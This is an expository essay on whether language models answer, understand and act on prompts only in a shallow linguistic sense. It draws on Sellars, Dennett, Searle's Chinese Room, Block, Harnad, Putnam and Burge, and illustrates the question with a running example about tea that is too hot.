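# Whether language models answer, understand and act on prompts only in a shallow, linguistic sense

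## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, which it learns to do from a very large collection of human writing. Suppose a user types, "My tea is too hot to drink, what should I do?" and the model suggests waiting a few minutes or adding some cold water. The advice is good, but the model has never felt heat. If it was trained only on text, anything it learned about heat came from words.

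Philosophers disagree about how to describe this. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from plain observations, such as that chatbots answer questions, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. The opposite view is that the program shuffles symbols and understands nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the field "deeply divided", traces this view to a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A third description, between these two, is that the model answers, understands and acts on the prompt, but only in a linguistic sense. On this description, the model has states about heat, but they connect to little besides other words. That may be a coherent kind of mental state or ordinary understanding under a new name, or there may be no such state.

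The description best fits a purely linguistic system, one trained only on text, with only text as input and output. This is an idealisation, since many systems in 2026 also take images and use tools.

### Answering, understanding, acting

The model answered in the thin sense that its words fit the question. A person who gives the same advice seems to do more. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes human answers as things people do for a reason: the speaker wants to help and believes that these words express what the other person wants to know. It is doubtful that a model has any such desire. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) notes that training on human ratings tracks what raters prefer in aggregate, not the attitudes of the current user. It also describes a conflict among three claims. The suggestion about cold water looks meaningful,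 philosophers of language have reasons to think that an utterance means something only if the speaker intends to communicate something by it, and chatbots may well have no such intentions. At least one of these claims must be false.

"Understood" is hard to define even for people. Frankish says he "sort of" understands a sentence about a forest of elm, ash and beech trees, because he could not identify those trees. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework that separates ability-based accounts of understanding from model-based ones. On an ability-based account, the model understands the prompt if it behaves well enough, by giving sensible advice about tea, then soup, then a baby's bath, and pointing out when cold water would spoil one of them. A model-based account also requires suitable representations inside the system, in this case presumably something that stands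 for a hot liquid losing heat to its surroundings, so the same program could count as understanding on one account but not on the other.

Saying that the model acted on the prompt also credits it with goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as something that can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, while desires represent a target or rank several possible ones. In the tea example, the model would need one state that represents the tea as too hot and another that ranks drinkable tea, or perhaps just a helpful reply, above the alternatives, and the two together would have to cause its words. The paper finds good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents in this sense. Still, the model only produces a sentence, which leaves the user to pour the water.

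### States about things, and the concepts in them

Beliefs, desires and intentions are all intentional states, which in philosophy means states that are about something. The term doesn't refer specifically to doing things on purpose. Believing that the tea is hot is an intentional state in this sense, and so is planning to cool it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry connects the term with the Latin *tendere* and with a picture of the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets.

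The content of such a state is what it represents, and we usually state it with a that-clause, such as "that the tea is too hot." Different attitudes can have the same content. The user believes that the tea is too hot, while someone with a lukewarm cup might wish that it were. A state can also be about something that is not there. If the user typed the sentence as a test, with no cup on the table, a model that believed the tea was too hot would have a false belief, but the belief would still be about tea.

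A concept is a component of thought that lets a thinker think about a thing, kind or property, such as heat. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, treats concepts as mental representations that refer to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine. Someone who can think that the tea is hot, and who has the concept of a stove, can also think that the stove is hot. Shea distinguishes a concept from the information a person stores with it, which he calls "conceptions": typical examples, theories, what a thing is good for, sensory images and feelings. Because the two are separate, a person can think about heat while holding false beliefs about it, such as that tea cools because coldness flows into the cup.

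So having a concept takes much less than mastering it. In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, the philosopher Derek Ball compares mastering a concept to mastering the piano. He observes that a pianist may have fast fingers but no feeling for the music, or improvise brilliantly without being able to read a note, and that no single skill amounts to mastery. Mastery of a concept can likewise involve a mix of knowledge, recognition, reasoning, experience, and links to the outside world and to other speakers. Ball therefore warns that saying only that someone has not mastered a concept explains very little, because it leaves open what is missing and whether it matters to the task. For example, a person who wrongly thinks that one is a prime number can still prove that there are infinitely many primes.

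The same goes for a model that has not mastered heat. It helps to say which connections it lacks.

| What the concept of heat connects to | In a person | Could a text-only system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inferences | Concluding from "the kettle just boiled" that the tea will scald | Yes, at least where people's writing reflects the inference |
| Explanation | Saying why a lid keeps tea hot | Yes, in words |
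| Recognition by touch | Feeling that the cup is hot | No; it can only sort descriptions of hot things |
| Action | Blowing on the tea, pulling a hand away | Only through words that somebody else acts on |
| Experience | Knowing how a scald feels, and dreading it | None that hot things cause; text describes it |
| Other speakers | Using "heat" as neighbours and physicists use it | Philosophers disagree |

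For the rows marked yes, a model could draw the inference, but whether a given model does so reliably has to be tested. Shea thinks the success of language models makes it more plausible that speakers broadly share certain patterns of inference, which would explain how a system could pick them up from the way words occur together. He adds that this does not show that the models understand.

It is unclear how much it matters that a system lacks a connection in one of the rows marked no. Shea reports that some patients who have lost the motor abilities that go with a concept such as "hammer" can still name a pictured hammer and say what it is for. That counts against the idea that a concept is a simulation of sensing and moving. It gives weaker support to the case for a text-only system, because the patients lack only one of many kinds of connection, while the system lacks every kind that does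 not pass through text.

### How a language model comes to answer

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train a neural network to predict text. The network is a web of simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the earlier ones, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "My tea is too hot to", a good predictor gives "drink" a high probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token was "drink", the penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave it one chance in two, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, using a body of text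 that often runs to trillions of words. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as good at continuing text and unreliable at following instructions. Given a question, it might continue with "she asked", as a novel would.

Post-training turns this predictor into something that replies. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction objective but applies it to instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies, a separate network learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the language model's weights to favour replies that this second network scores highly. Some developers add rewards computed by a program rather than a learned network. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives unit tests for code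 and exact-match checks as examples. All these methods change the predictor itself rather than adding a filter on the outside. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that fine-tuning rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot have states about heat. They object that post-training optimises for other things, and that the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. To find out what it does, one has to look at the trained model. In their worked example, a model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Modern models do this well. When researchers erased the information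 about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, its verbs stopped agreeing correctly with their subjects. The network had been using that information, though the training objective contains no term for it.

None of that concerns heat. The point also doesn't particularly support the view that models understand, because an objective can allow states about heat without guaranteeing them.

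### Three uses of "shallow"

People who discuss language models call several unrelated things shallow, and the tea case is hard to discuss until they come apart.

One of the ideas behind the question is a theory of what belief and desire are. On what Frankish calls a shallow theory, to believe that the tea is hot is to be disposed to respond appropriately across a wide range of situations, whatever goes on inside. On a deep theory, the belief is an inner state that represents the tea as hot and causes behaviour. A shallow theorist would therefore ask the model more questions, to see whether it advises against handing the cup to a toddler and refrains from suggesting the microwave, while a deep theorist would want to examine the model's internals.

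A thinker's grasp of a concept can also be shallow, meaning that the thinker has a state whose content involves the concept but has few of the abilities that normally go with it. For example, someone who can talk about heat but cannot feel it, flee it or use it has a shallow grasp of heat. This sense of "shallow" is the one that matters for the claim that models understand linguistically.

Finally, shallow processing means getting the right output from surface regularities. A program that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun will be right most of the time, but it will write "the keys to the cabinet is." Millière and Buckner mention models that solve advanced mathematics problems but get some variations on the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers wrong, which suggests that the models' correct answers depended partly on familiar wording.

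Shallow processing, a shallow grasp of a subject and a shallow theory of belief are independent of one another. People who have felt heat all their lives sometimes process an argument shallowly and accept an invalid one because its conclusion is believable. A model might work out how fast tea cools by an intricate and quite general internal procedure and still have a shallow grasp of heat. A shallow theory of belief doesn't by itself imply anything about how rich a believer's grasp is, so a philosopher who holds one can still credit a cat with a good practical knowledge of stoves.

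### Two objections

Researchers already use qualified states of roughly the required sort. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, "roughly, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks", from the embodied and experiential understanding of human beings, and holds that current models show a good deal of the first in bounded domains but lack the second. A critic can reply that using information appropriately across tasks is just what understanding is, so the word "functional" only indicates how the system came by its understanding or what else it lacks. This reply, the relabelling objection, is stronger on views that require little of a mental state. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing some mental states to language models where those states are metaphysically undemanding. If belief is one of them, the model may simply believe that the tea is hot.

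A model can be described as believing that the tea is hot, or as believing that the sentence "the tea is hot" is a good one to use here. The second description sounds more modest and more linguistic, but Frankish suspects that descriptions paired in this way would predict the same responses. If they do, then on a shallow theory they are "notational variants" of each other. A deep theorist can still insist that the two descriptions ascribe different inner states, and that at most one of them is true.

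According to the emptiness objection, something is left after the qualification, but it is not an intentional state. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from derived intentionality, the aboutness that a thing has only because others use or interpret it. A person who believes there is a dog in front of them when there is none is mistaken, whereas a road sign turned by the wind misleads drivers without itself being mistaken about where the town is. If the model's reply about cold water is like the sign, all the aboutness in the exchange belongs to the user and to the people who wrote the training text.

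A related worry is how much one can remove from a belief before it loses its content. Frankish recalls the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who allowed that a thermostat might count as having a very simple sort of belief, though not the belief that the room is too hot. It cannot tell rooms or temperatures from anything else, so at best it believes that the something is too something. A language model makes far more distinctions, separating hot tea from hot curry, hot tempers and hot goods in thousands of contexts. The objector will answer that these are all distinctions among words, and that no number of them adds up to a state about heat.

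### Three tests for a qualified state

No author cited here offers a single procedure for deciding between these replies. The three tests below are this report's own, and a qualified state such as linguistic understanding has to pass all three.

Linguistic understanding must be able to occur without the full state, so there has to be some person or system that understands heat linguistically but not in the ordinary way. The model that gave advice about tea is such a case only if the ordinary state includes something the model lacks, such as touch or action. If understanding heat takes only verbal abilities, and the model has them, then it understands heat and there is no separate state to name.

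The claim that a model understands only in a linguistic sense must also predict something that a claim of ordinary understanding would not. If a model's grasp of heat depends on text, it should do well on things people often write about, such as milk, lids and cold water, and worse on things people know by touch but rarely record, such as how long one can comfortably hold a thin metal mug compared with a thick clay one. Ordinary understanding gives no reason to expect errors there in particular. If models failed only where people fail, the word "linguistic" would add nothing to the description.

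To count as a representation, an internal state must also be correct or incorrect about something. Millière and Buckner explain why this condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose that flies trigger a state in a frog's brain, and that bees sometimes do too. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for flies-or-bees and can never be wrong. To allow for error, theories of representation usually appeal to what a state is *supposed* to track because evolution or learning selected it for that job.

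Suppose a user mentions that the tea has been on the table for two hours, and the model still warns that it could scald. The warning is wrong by anyone's standard, but so is the reading of a broken barometer. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* calls this thin normativity, which may apply to any system whose outputs somebody can evaluate. The test requires more than a wrong output. On a deep theory, the model must have an inner state whose function is to register whether the tea is hot, that state must register hot when the tea is cold, and it must cause the warning. Researchers could check the last condition by altering the state and seeing whether the warning disappears. On a shallow theory, the model's replies must instead form a whole pattern that makes sense only if the model takes the tea to be hot.

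The third test is hard to meet together with the other two. The more a linguistic state about heat differs from the ordinary one, the more easily it counts as a separate state, but the harder it is to say what it is still right or wrong about.

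## Using words without the rest of a mind: Sellars, Dennett and Searle, 1954 to 1990

Decades before any program could give decent advice, philosophers were arguing about how much of a mind a speaker needs. The debate about language models takes many of its terms from a few of their texts.

### Sellars: moves, entries and exits

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars compares using a language to playing a game such as chess. A sentence that a speaker accepts is like a position on the board, and going from one sentence to another by the rules is like a move. A speaker might move from "the kettle has just boiled" to "the water in it is hot". That step depends on what "boiled" and "hot" mean rather than on formal logic alone, and for Sellars the correctness of such steps is a large part of what gives the words their meaning.

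Unlike chess, language connects to things outside the game. When a speaker touches a hot cup and responds with "this is hot", Sellars calls the step a language entry transition. The speaker reaches a position in the game without moving from another position, because a hot cup is not a sentence. A language departure transition goes the other way, from "I shall put this down now" to putting the cup down. An ordinary speaker's use of "hot" is part of a pattern that includes entries, departures and moves from one sentence to another.

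Sellars also needed to explain how anyone learns such a game. If learners had to understand the rules first, they would already need a language to understand them in. He answered that behaviour can occur because it fits a pattern, even if nobody has the pattern in mind. Bees dance as they do because dances of that shape helped earlier bees survive, though no bee intends the dance. Adults shape children's speech in a comparable way before the children can state any rule. Training a language model seems to fit this description too, at least for the moves in the game.

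Suppose only the moves between sentences remain. The player can still go from "the kettle has just boiled" to "the tea will scald" to "wait a few minutes", and each step is good, but it is less clear that the steps are about heat. Heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one until their temperatures are equal, much as water flows between connected tanks until its levels are equal. If the player had only a dozen sentences of this sort, they could be about temperatures or water levels, and nothing in the moves would determine which. Adding sentences about fevers and melting butter would rule out water levels, though perhaps not every alternative.

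Frankish likens what chatbots do to Sellars's game without the entries and exits. Sellars does not settle whether what remains is still a language, and Gauker (2025) objects that he never clearly explains the nature of his moves and transitions. If a step between sentences counts as a move only within the whole game, removing the entries and exits leaves only marks that follow other marks. If steps between sentences carry some meaning by themselves, what remains is still a language, though a poorer one.

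### Dennett: believing something and betting on a sentence

In the collection *Brainstorms*, first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) distinguishes two states that English speakers call belief. People and animals share the basic one, which comes in degrees, shows directly in behaviour, and is best described without reference to any language. A cat that keeps off the stove has beliefs of this kind.

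People also assent to sentences. Dennett takes this idea from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who saw people as collectors of true sentences and assent as something like a bet on truth. Dennett adds the name "opinion" for the resulting state. An opinion is all or nothing, even when the person's confidence in it wavers. He compares it to a decision to buy a boat. The buyer may later have doubts or stop wanting the boat, but the commitment stands until the buyer backs out.

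Dennett takes his example from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. A character reads in a newspaper that "Balzac was married in Berditchev", mutters it twice and says he must make a note of it. Another character repeats it. Dennett isn't sure whether either of them believed it, but he says he has never forgotten the sentence himself and would bet on it in a quiz show if the stakes were right. He finds this state "radically unlike" what he believes through his senses at any moment, which he does not put into sentences.

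People can also hold opinions that don't affect what they do. A smoker may sincerely accept an argument that cigarettes are harmful and still light another one. On Dennett's account, the smoker has acquired an opinion without the matching belief, and people's beliefs and desires, not their opinions, predict what they do. He adds that some opinions come from verbal indoctrination in childhood rather than from thinking, which leaves people willing to "parade as true" sentences they have never examined.

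An opinion therefore looks like a promising model for linguistic understanding. It is a real state of a person, it is about something, and it may have little effect on what the person does outside conversation. But Dennett describes it as an addition to a mind that already has beliefs and desires. People bet on sentences because they want true ones, and their animal-level beliefs explain which bets they place. Dennett says that animals have beliefs without opinions, but he does not describe a creature with opinions and no beliefs. Anyone who credits a text-only model with opinions has to say what in the model places the bets. They also have to say where an opinion gets its content when the bettor barely understands the sentence. One possible source is deference to other speakers.

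### The intentional stance and the thermostat

Three years later, Dennett (1981) asked in *True Believers* what it takes to have any belief at all. His answer relies on a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour can be predicted this way "reliably and voluminously" is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". His account is the best-known example of what the previous section called a shallow theory.

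The obvious objection to Dennett's account is that it counts everything as a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett excludes the lectern because this exercise predicts nothing that people didn't already know. He also denies that whether something has beliefs is up to the observer. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict each movement of a broker's finger and still miss the real pattern that countless other movements would have placed the same order for the same shares.

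Dennett uses the thermostat to test how little something needs to count as a believer. At best, it believes that something is too something. It has "no concept of heat or of a boiler", he writes, and with different attachments the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

Dennett then improves the device in steps. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so it can be told how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without rebuilding, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. By then it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett insists that there is "no magic moment" on the way, and that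 the difference between people and thermostats is one of degree, though an enormous one.

Frankish condenses Dennett's caution into a rule that we should not ascribe richer or more specific content than prediction requires. In the thermostat passage itself, Dennett relies on something slightly different, which is how poor the device's links to the world are. The two considerations support the same ascription for a thermostat, but they can support different ones for a text-only model. "Something is too something" is too vague to predict what the model will say about tea that has stood for two hours, so we need to ascribe some content about tea and heat. But the model's links to actual tea are very poor, since they all pass through text that somebody else wrote.

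One of Dennett's notes may support the case for language models. He borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer the coded text, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decodings both fit it. If that carries over, a system with a vast number of connections among words could have quite specific content despite having few links to anything else. But Dennett also expects a system with rich beliefs to change its state when its surroundings change, and a text-only model's state will not change as the tea cools unless someone types that it is cooling.

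Dennett gives a further reason for care with systems that deal only in sentences. A customer who asks for baked beans does not expect the waiter to ask how many, but language often forces people to say something more exact than they had in mind. He concludes that sentences may be a poor guide to beliefs in general. The same caution seems right for a chatbot, since the precision of "let it cool for four minutes" is no evidence of an equally precise state behind it.

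### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) argues against what Searle calls strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, though the story doesn't mention whether he did. Schank's program could also answer questions of this kind.

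Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to work out which symbols to hand back in response to which others, identifying each symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. He becomes so skilled at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

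1. The man in the room carries out the program, so he has everything that the program could give a computer.
2. He does not understand the story, or any other Chinese.
3. So carrying out this program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. The same would hold for any other program, because a person could follow its formal rules without understanding anything.
5. So no program is enough for understanding by itself.

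Searle combines this conclusion with the premise that certain brain processes produce intentionality. It follows that the brain does not produce it just by running a program, and he adds that any artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that Martians made of other stuff might have minds too. Searle later compressed the reasoning into what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* article calls a "derivation from axioms". The axioms are that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that form alone neither constitutes content nor suffices for it. He concludes that programs do not suffice for minds. He uses the room to persuade people of the axiom about form and content.

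Most critics attack the step from the man to the computer. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. If the critic says that two systems now share one head, Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

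This answer is weaker than it looks. Searle reasons that if the man does not understand, the system cannot either, because the system is just a part of him. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a stove is hot in a cold kitchen. The remark about squiggles describes what the man knows about the symbols, which Searle's critics never disputed. Searle argues more convincingly that matching inputs and outputs, with a program in between, is a poor reason to credit a system with understanding, since by that standard his stomach would understand things too.

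In the robot reply, the computer has a camera and limbs, so it can see a hamburger and pick it up. Searle first notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than symbols. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he knows none of this and goes on matching shapes. So for Searle, what Sellars would call entries and exits add no understanding. Nor does it matter to him if the program copies the brain neuron by neuron. A man could produce the same formal structure by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Pointing out that a language model is a neural network would presumably not persuade Searle either.

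Searle's treatment of the robot is awkward for the qualified view. If he is right, adding a camera to a text-only model would not give it any understanding it lacks. A robot that burns its gripper on the kettle would understand no more than the model does, so calling the model's understanding "linguistic" would not distinguish it from the robot's.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He therefore allows for shallow understanding, such as his own of German, but he says the computer's understanding is not partial in this way: "it is zero". Searle also links understanding to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that those who reject this link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.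 The man's sense that the symbols mean nothing to him would then be weaker evidence against understanding.

### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

People say that an automatic door knows when to open, and Searle has to explain why this is harmless. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he contrasts three remarks: that the speaker is thirsty, that the speaker's lawn is thirsty, and that a French sentence means "I am very thirsty". The thirsty person is in a state that is about drinking, regardless of what anyone else thinks, and Searle calls its intentionality intrinsic (others say original). The French sentence has only derived intentionality, like a road sign. The lawn has neither kind. It only behaves a little as if it wanted water, and describing it as having this "as-if" intentionality is a figure of speech.

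According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* section, the meaning of words is derived from the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain. Murphy (2014) quotes Searle as calling linguistic meaning "a real form of intentionality" nonetheless, so Searle can agree that the model's reply about cold water is about tea. But he cannot agree that the model has a thin but real state about tea, because his scheme has no place for real but shallow states that belong to the program. For him, saying that the model understands something is like saying that a lawn is thirsty.

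Dennett rejected the scheme itself. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he describes a drinks machine that enters a certain inner state when it detects an American quarter. A Panamanian coin of the same size and weight triggers the same state, which in the United States is a mistake. If someone ships the machine to Panama to accept the local coin, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle would say that this depends on the owners' intentions. Dennett replies that human states get their content in much the same way, from what natural selection favoured them for doing, so nobody's intentionality is original. On this view, a machine could make mistakes as long as something determines what its states are for.

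### Block's machine and Harnad's dictionary

Searle asks his readers to consult their sense of what a man in a room would understand. Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) relies less on their intuitions. Block imagines programmers writing down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly, a very large but finite number. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with whatever the two sides have typed so far, and prints the next line. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", although it can respond sensibly to anything. The programmers thought of all its clever replies, including any puns.

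The machine shows that being able to give sensible replies isn't enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces them. This is a problem for any shallow theory that looks only at responses. Block doesn't require the processing to resemble a human being's. He thinks Martians who reasoned by quite different methods could be intelligent, and so could a machine designed with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. He admits that he can't say exactly what richness of processing is required for intelligence.

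Simple arithmetic suggests that language models do not resemble Block's machine. If a user had only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would give 10³⁰ different sequences, and a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights could not hold a separate entry for each. Dennett makes a related point about brains. Small increases in what a system can handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a compact system that copes with almost anything must be using some systematic principles. This does not refute Block, who needs only a possible machine, but it makes his machine a poor guide to actual ones.

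In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named a different difficulty. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would look up one string of marks and find only more marks. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would keep going from one string of marks to another forever.

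Harnad's example shows that at least some words must get their meaning from something other than words, but not that every word must. In his illustration, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. He proposed to ground the basic words in sensory representations that are not themselves symbols, which is why he could expect more from robots than Searle did. He and Dennett also draw opposite conclusions from codebreaking. Dennett's note concerns how many decodings fit a long text, whereas Harnad asks how a system with only the text could have any decoding at all. A proof that only one decoding exists would not answer Harnad's question.

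### Who has room for a middle state

Dennett's view leaves the most room for a shallow kind of belief, because he thinks that to believe something is to fit a predictive pattern, and that both these patterns and a system's links to the world vary by degree. But the result is ordinary belief with thinner content. This invites the relabelling objection, since a model with a thin belief about heat simply believes less about heat. Dennett treats opinions as a separate kind of state, but he thinks only a believer can hold them.

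Sellars's picture allows a middle state only if we add the premise that moves between sentences keep some of their meaning without the entries and exits. Harnad denies this for a purely linguistic system because he holds that symbols never become meaningful through other symbols alone. But he can allow a middle state in a system that has grounded a few of its words and learned the rest from descriptions. Block says only that the processing counts, which leaves the question open.

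Searle rules out partial intentionality for anything that has only a program. He assumes that intentionality depends on causal powers that no program supplies, so improving the program does not produce even a small amount of it.

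## Human speakers who half understand their words, and the extension to machines, 1975 to 2021

Frankish's example of trees he could not identify belongs to a discussion that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam began in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. He associates both words only with a common tree that sheds its leaves. Yet the words apply to different trees even when he uses them. If he points to a beech and says "that's an elm", he has said something false. The ideas in a speaker's head therefore do not settle what a word applies to.

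To rule out a hidden difference in his mind that separates "elm" from "beech", Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that people there call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam lives there. The two men have the same mental images and would make the same remarks about trees, yet when the duplicate says "elm" he means beech. The difference in what they mean must therefore come from something outside their heads.

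Putnam argues that what a half-understood word applies to depends mainly on other people, through what he calls the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but only the testers need to know the test, because the others can ask them when in doubt. Putnam compares such a word to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use alone. When he says "elm", the word applies to elms because he belongs to a community in which some people can recognise them.

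The physical world also helps determine what a word refers to. In another version of Putnam's story, the lakes of Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so speakers had no expert to rely on. Putnam holds that "water" still referred to different liquids on the two planets, because people on each used it for whatever was the same liquid as their local samples. A text-only system has no samples of its own, and philosophers dispute whether its words refer to anything through the people who have them.

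Putnam thinks that speakers must know a minimum about a word themselves, even if they rely on others for the rest. Someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger", even if the word still applies to tigers when he says it. English speakers have to know that tigers are striped and be able to tell them from leopards, but they need to know much less about elms. Putnam imagines a tribe that requires its members to distinguish elms from beeches, and he concludes that the minimum depends on the culture and the topic.

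A text-only system would do far better than the snowball speaker, since it could describe a tiger and explain how one differs from a leopard. But Putnam also says that every speaker today must be able to recognise water under normal conditions, and "hot" seems to be like "water" in this respect. People rely on physicists to explain what heat is, but they judge for themselves whether soup is hot. A text-only system would have to leave that judgement to others.

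### The man with arthritis in his thigh

Putnam's argument concerns what words apply to. The American philosopher Tyler Burge extended it to what people think. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, for example that his wrists and fingers hurt more than his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. He tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

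The patient is wrong about what arthritis is, and any dictionary could have corrected him, but he still seems to have been thinking about arthritis. Both he and the doctor treat the doctor's remark as a correction. If he had been thinking about some broader ailment of his own invention, his fear might have been true, and the remark would not have contradicted it. The two men also agree about his wrists, which is easiest to explain if they have been talking about the same disease all along.

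Burge then changes only the man's community. The man has the same body and pains, and has heard and spoken the same words, but doctors and dictionaries now use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. He says the same sentence to his doctor, but Burge argues that he has no belief about arthritis. Nobody around him uses the word to mean arthritis, and he has no other word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. The two versions of the man differ only in the people around them, so the difference in their beliefs must come from those people.

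The community can play this role even if nobody ever corrects the man. Burge notes that the man could have died right after voicing his fear, and it would still have been a fear about arthritis.

Burge's *Other Bodies* applies the same reasoning to Putnam's Twin Earth and criticises Putnam for describing the duplicates as having the same thoughts. Someone on Earth who hopes there is water nearby has a different hope from their duplicate, who has never encountered water. Burge adds that someone thinking about aluminium, elms or mackerel might have no clear idea how the thing looks, feels, smells or tastes. Such a person is fairly close to a text-only system, but someone who doesn't know how mackerel tastes has usually tasted other food, which a text-only system has not.

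According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge*, many philosophers rejected Burge's general view at first, but few denied it by the early twenty-first century. McKinsey dissents in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, arguing that Burge's arthritis example comes nowhere near showing what philosophers on both sides of the debate have claimed it shows.

If Burge is right, people commonly have a shallow grasp of concepts they use. His patient has an ordinary belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, not a merely linguistic one, even though he has a poor grasp of the concept of arthritis. If a language model is like the patient, it has ordinary beliefs about heat, and "linguistic" describes only how well it grasps what they are about. The comparison therefore offers an answer to the emptiness objection, but it also strengthens the relabelling objection.

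### Having a concept without understanding it

It is not obvious how a person can have a concept and fail to understand it. Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, quotes the philosopher Kent Bach as saying he had no idea what understanding a concept could be beyond possessing it. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss has raised a similar worry. If using a concept in thought is the same as grasping it, Burge's patient cannot use the concept without grasping it.

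Abath explains that the philosopher Christopher Peacocke responded by separating what it takes to master a concept from what makes it true to say that someone has a belief involving it. The second is less demanding. For the concept red, it requires that a person sincerely asserts sentences containing "red", knows roughly what kind of word it is, and defers to other speakers in using it. Burge's patient meets the corresponding condition for arthritis. A chatbot might too, if its replies count as sincere assertions and it can defer to other speakers.

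According to some theories, what a thinker must do to possess a concept determines which concept it is. Verdejo and de Donato Rodríguez (2015), in *Partial Understanding and Concept Possession*, argue that such theories face a dilemma over people who half understand a concept. Suppose possessing the concept of arthritis requires treating it as a disease of the joints. Burge's patient then fails the requirement, and the theory does not cover many of the thoughts people actually have. If the requirement is loosened to include him, it also seems to include his counterpart in the other community, who has a different concept, so it would no longer distinguish the two concepts.

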